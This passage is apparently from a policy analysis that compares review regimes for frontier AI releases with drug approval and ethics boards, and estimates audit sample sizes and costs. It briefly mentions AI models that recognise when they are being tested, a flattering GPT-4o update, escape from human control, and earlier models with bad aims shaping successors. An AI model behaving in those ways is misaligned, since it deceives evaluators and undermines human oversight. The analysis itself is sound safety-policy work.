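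That calculation measures how much a wait slows AI down, but the wait's value as a safety review depends on what testers can do in that time. Fourteen days are enough for about half of a typical evaluation under Europe's code of practice. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* records that METR had access to GPT-5 for about four weeks before its release in 2025 and spent three of them on active testing. Anthropic's staff could run tests they had already prepared within 14 days, but outsiders starting from scratch would struggle. Unless somebody checks the results, a company can also wait out the period without learning much.

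### Reviews from research to release

OpenAI reviews a model at several points. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and release. During research, the company keeps the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. For internal use it tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely, and on release it adds protection against large-scale misuse. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from OpenAI, starts earlier, calling for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

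A model's ability determines how strong its safeguards must be. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold cannot be released until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, and one that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards while it is still in development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that GPT-6 Astra reached Critical for cyberattacks because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

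At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. The people who sort the models therefore work for the company that wants to sell them. OpenAI has begun letting in outsiders from four organisations, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. But MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that access under the pilot looks much more restricted than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised.

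OpenAI relies on stopping a model quickly if a review gets something wrong. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

| Design | Who sorts the models | What triggers the heavier review | After a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Way | CAISI or a licensed auditor | Any planned release of a frontier model | The reviewer can reverse a time-limited decision |
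| FRONTIER Act | Thresholds in the law | Training above 10²⁶ operations by a very large developer | A report within seven days, and suspension if catastrophe is imminent |
| Wang's wait | The developer, with an auditor | A substantial gain over the last model to complete a wait | A penalty if the developer wrongly claimed an exemption |
| Anthropic's wait | Anthropic | Plans to use a new frontier model in AI research | Left to Anthropic |
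| OpenAI's stages | OpenAI's leaders | A move to the next stage, or a capability threshold | OpenAI restricts or stops the model |

### Safeguards from drugs and research ethics

Under US research rules, a study that fits no exempt category goes to an ethics board. Sexton's plan has a similar default for frontier models. The FRONTIER Act does the opposite, exempting a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations from review unless the law changes. A regulator could instead default to full review of every new model from a big developer and, as Europe's code does, make the developer justify anything lighter in writing. This default can waste a lot of time, as it did on ethics boards. But those boards handle thousands of studies, and there are only dozens of major model releases a year.

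Wang's proposal compares each model with the last one that completed a wait, which stops small gains from adding up unnoticed. But completing a wait is easier than passing a full review, so a model that had only ten days of light testing would become the standard for the next. Changing the standard only after a full assessment would be safer. The FRONTIER Act leaves its Under Secretary to define a "substantial modification", so the regulations could include this comparison without a new law.

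Reviewers also need a way to find dangers that aren't on a list. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk by a short list that includes help with weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and escape from human control, and it counts only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Testers who work from such a list will not look for much else. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model after limited internal use revealed failures that existing tests had missed. Sexton asks for a "holistic" evaluation but doesn't say how to get one. A reviewer could reserve a fixed part of the testing time, perhaps a fifth, for people to explore the model without a checklist. They should be able to send a model to full review on suspicion alone, since OpenAI overruled that kind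 of evidence when it released its flattering GPT-4o update.

Since 2022 the FDA has been able to require that a drug's confirmatory trial be under way before approval. None of the AI proposals has quite the same condition. A similar rule for models would let a developer release a model on quick tests only if a slower study had already begun, such as an experiment on whether the model helps novices with laboratory work. The developer would set a completion date and agree beforehand which result would make it restrict the model, so that it could not dispute a bad result for years as Makena's maker did.

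Two of the proposals include expiry dates. Sexton wants every decision to have a time limit, whether it blocks a model or lets it through. Under the FRONTIER Act, suspensions lapse unless the Secretary renews them, but a model already on sale needs no renewal. The criterion for the expedited lane could also expire, say after a year, unless the regulator published which models had used the lane and what had gone wrong. Renewal alone is a poor safeguard, since Congress used renewals of the drug fee law to widen the expedited lane for drugs.

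### What random audits can find

A regulator could also pick some models from the expedited lane at random and give them a full review. Suppose that a share *p* of the models in the lane are missed hazards, and that full review always recognises one. The chance that *n* audits find at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of cases are misses, full review of a random sample needs to cover at least 299 cases (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, rounded up) to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. If full review recognised only half the hazards, the sample would need 598 cases.

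| Share of lane cases that are misses | Audits needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 20% | 14 |

No regulator will have 299 frontier models to audit. If five developers each released a model every 49 days, they would produce about 37 a year, and officials who audited every release would need eight years to reach 299. By then the early results would be about models that nobody used any more.

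Percentages are a little misleading with so few models. If one of the 37 is dangerous, an auditor who picks ten has a 27% chance of including it, and would need to pick 36 for the chance to reach 95%. Even if ten audits find nothing, the miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Random audits of releases can therefore expose a badly broken screen but cannot show that a good one is safe.

Penalties may discourage cheating. If a company gains $20 million by keeping a model out of full review and has a one-in-ten chance of being audited, the penalty has to exceed $200 million to deter it. The FRONTIER Act's fine for most violations is $1 million a day, so the offence would have to last more than 200 days for the fine to exceed that amount. Penalties don't deter honest mistakes, because a company that believes its model is harmless doesn't think it is cheating.

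Audits work better on small updates or conversations than on releases, because a developer makes many updates and its models take part in millions of conversations. An auditor can easily collect 299 of either, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 1% of cases. But versions of one model share most of their faults, so they count for less than the same number of unrelated models. And if a fault appears in one conversation in a million, the auditor needs about 3 million conversations for the same chance of seeing it, and only automated monitoring can check that many.

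Because so few models are released, reviewing all of them may be affordable. Testing 37 models for 20 working days on each of the four risks in Europe's code would take 2,960 days, or the full-time work of 13 or 14 teams. CAISI could give each team $1.1 million from its present budget, but would have nothing left for its other duties. With $100 million, it could probably fund the teams comfortably, provided it could find the people. Hiring may be the harder part, since METR already supplies evaluators to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

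### Where models differ from drugs

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 far faster than the FDA has ever removed a drug. A developer that hosts its own model can therefore release it on somewhat weaker evidence, as long as someone is monitoring it and the harm builds up slowly. The developer of an open model can't withdraw it after release. The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this problem by giving the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, which requires a new report. It makes more sense to sort models by whether a mistake can be undone, with full review for every open model near the frontier, but none of the five designs does this.

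AI developers also use new models to write code and do research long before they sell them, whereas a drug company does not run its laboratories on an unapproved drug. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that misuse or misbehaviour inside the company could be unacceptable even before release, and that merely storing a powerful model creates a risk of theft. It calls for tests earlier in development and for forecasts of a model's abilities before training starts. On this point, the waiting periods are better designed than Sexton's vetting, which comes at release. The FRONTIER Act falls in between, because its verifiers must consider internal use but need not do so before it begins.

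Accelerated approval rests partly on consent. A patient with a fatal disease can choose an uncertain drug, and mostly bears the risk. If a model helps someone spread a virus or shut down a hospital's computers, the victims may never have used it. The FRONTIER Act weighs a model's total benefits against its catastrophic risk, regardless of who benefits and who bears the risk. This comparison can justify a release that the people in danger would have refused. The argument from desperate patients, which was a major reason for creating accelerated approval, therefore gives little support to expedited review of models.

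Drug reviewers agree that a good trial assigns patients at random and counts outcomes such as deaths, and the CAST trial settled its question that way. There is no such agreed method for AI models. Misbehaviour is particularly hard to test for because a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI says that safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power are an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity. Under the FRONTIER Act, each verifier would propose its own methods for the Under Secretary to approve. That could encourage better methods, but a developer could also choose the verifier with the easiest ones.

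Models are easier to study than drugs in one respect. Testers can run the same model thousands of times in a day, restore it to its starting state and try again with one thing changed, while a drug trial may have to wait three years to see which patients survive. A follow-up study too quick to be possible for a drug may therefore be reasonable for a model.

### The case against more delay

Delay deprives people of useful tools, including ones for defending themselves. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay published by a member of the AI Futures Project, adds that postponing a public release can increase the danger. The company keeps using the model and may build a stronger one with it, which may then build the next. By the time anyone reviews the release of a model capable of seizing power, an earlier model with bad aims may already have shaped it. Meanwhile, the public knows less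 about what AI can do, and a few people hold the best systems. The essay's example is the first version of Mythos, which Anthropic's staff had from 24 February 2026 but the public still did not have four months later.

The essay concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that biological weapons may favour attackers more than hacking does. It advises against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* turns this into a rule under which companies could do their research only with models they had already released. That would remove the incentive to hold a model back, but it might encourage companies to release too soon. The objection to delay counts heavily against vetting only at release, but much less against a review before internal use.

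Rivals may gain from one company's caution. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called that delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He put their lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If American companies alone adopted a 60-day wait and the four-month estimate is right, they would lose between a third and two-thirds of that lead. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back and has room for reasonable precautions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, which would require an international agreement because no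 such lead is that long.

Reviews can also protect the biggest firms from competition, because testing a start-up's only model costs about as much as testing one of a dozen at Google. Sexton wants a system light enough not to deter competitors. The FRONTIER Act addresses the problem by exempting smaller developers, so a company with $4 billion in revenue over three years would not need a licensed verifier, however dangerous its model. Publicly funding the tests would help start-ups without exempting them.

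Finally, reviewers who must examine everything may do none of it properly. The complaint is familiar from ethics boards, and FDA staff had the same trouble with the priority vouchers. If every adjustment to a chatbot required a full review, the 14 teams would soon have to grow to hundreds, and most of them would find nothing. That is a good argument for an expedited lane for minor updates and for weaker versions of a model that outsiders have already tested. Developers' strongest new models are so few that the argument gives little reason to let them skip full review.
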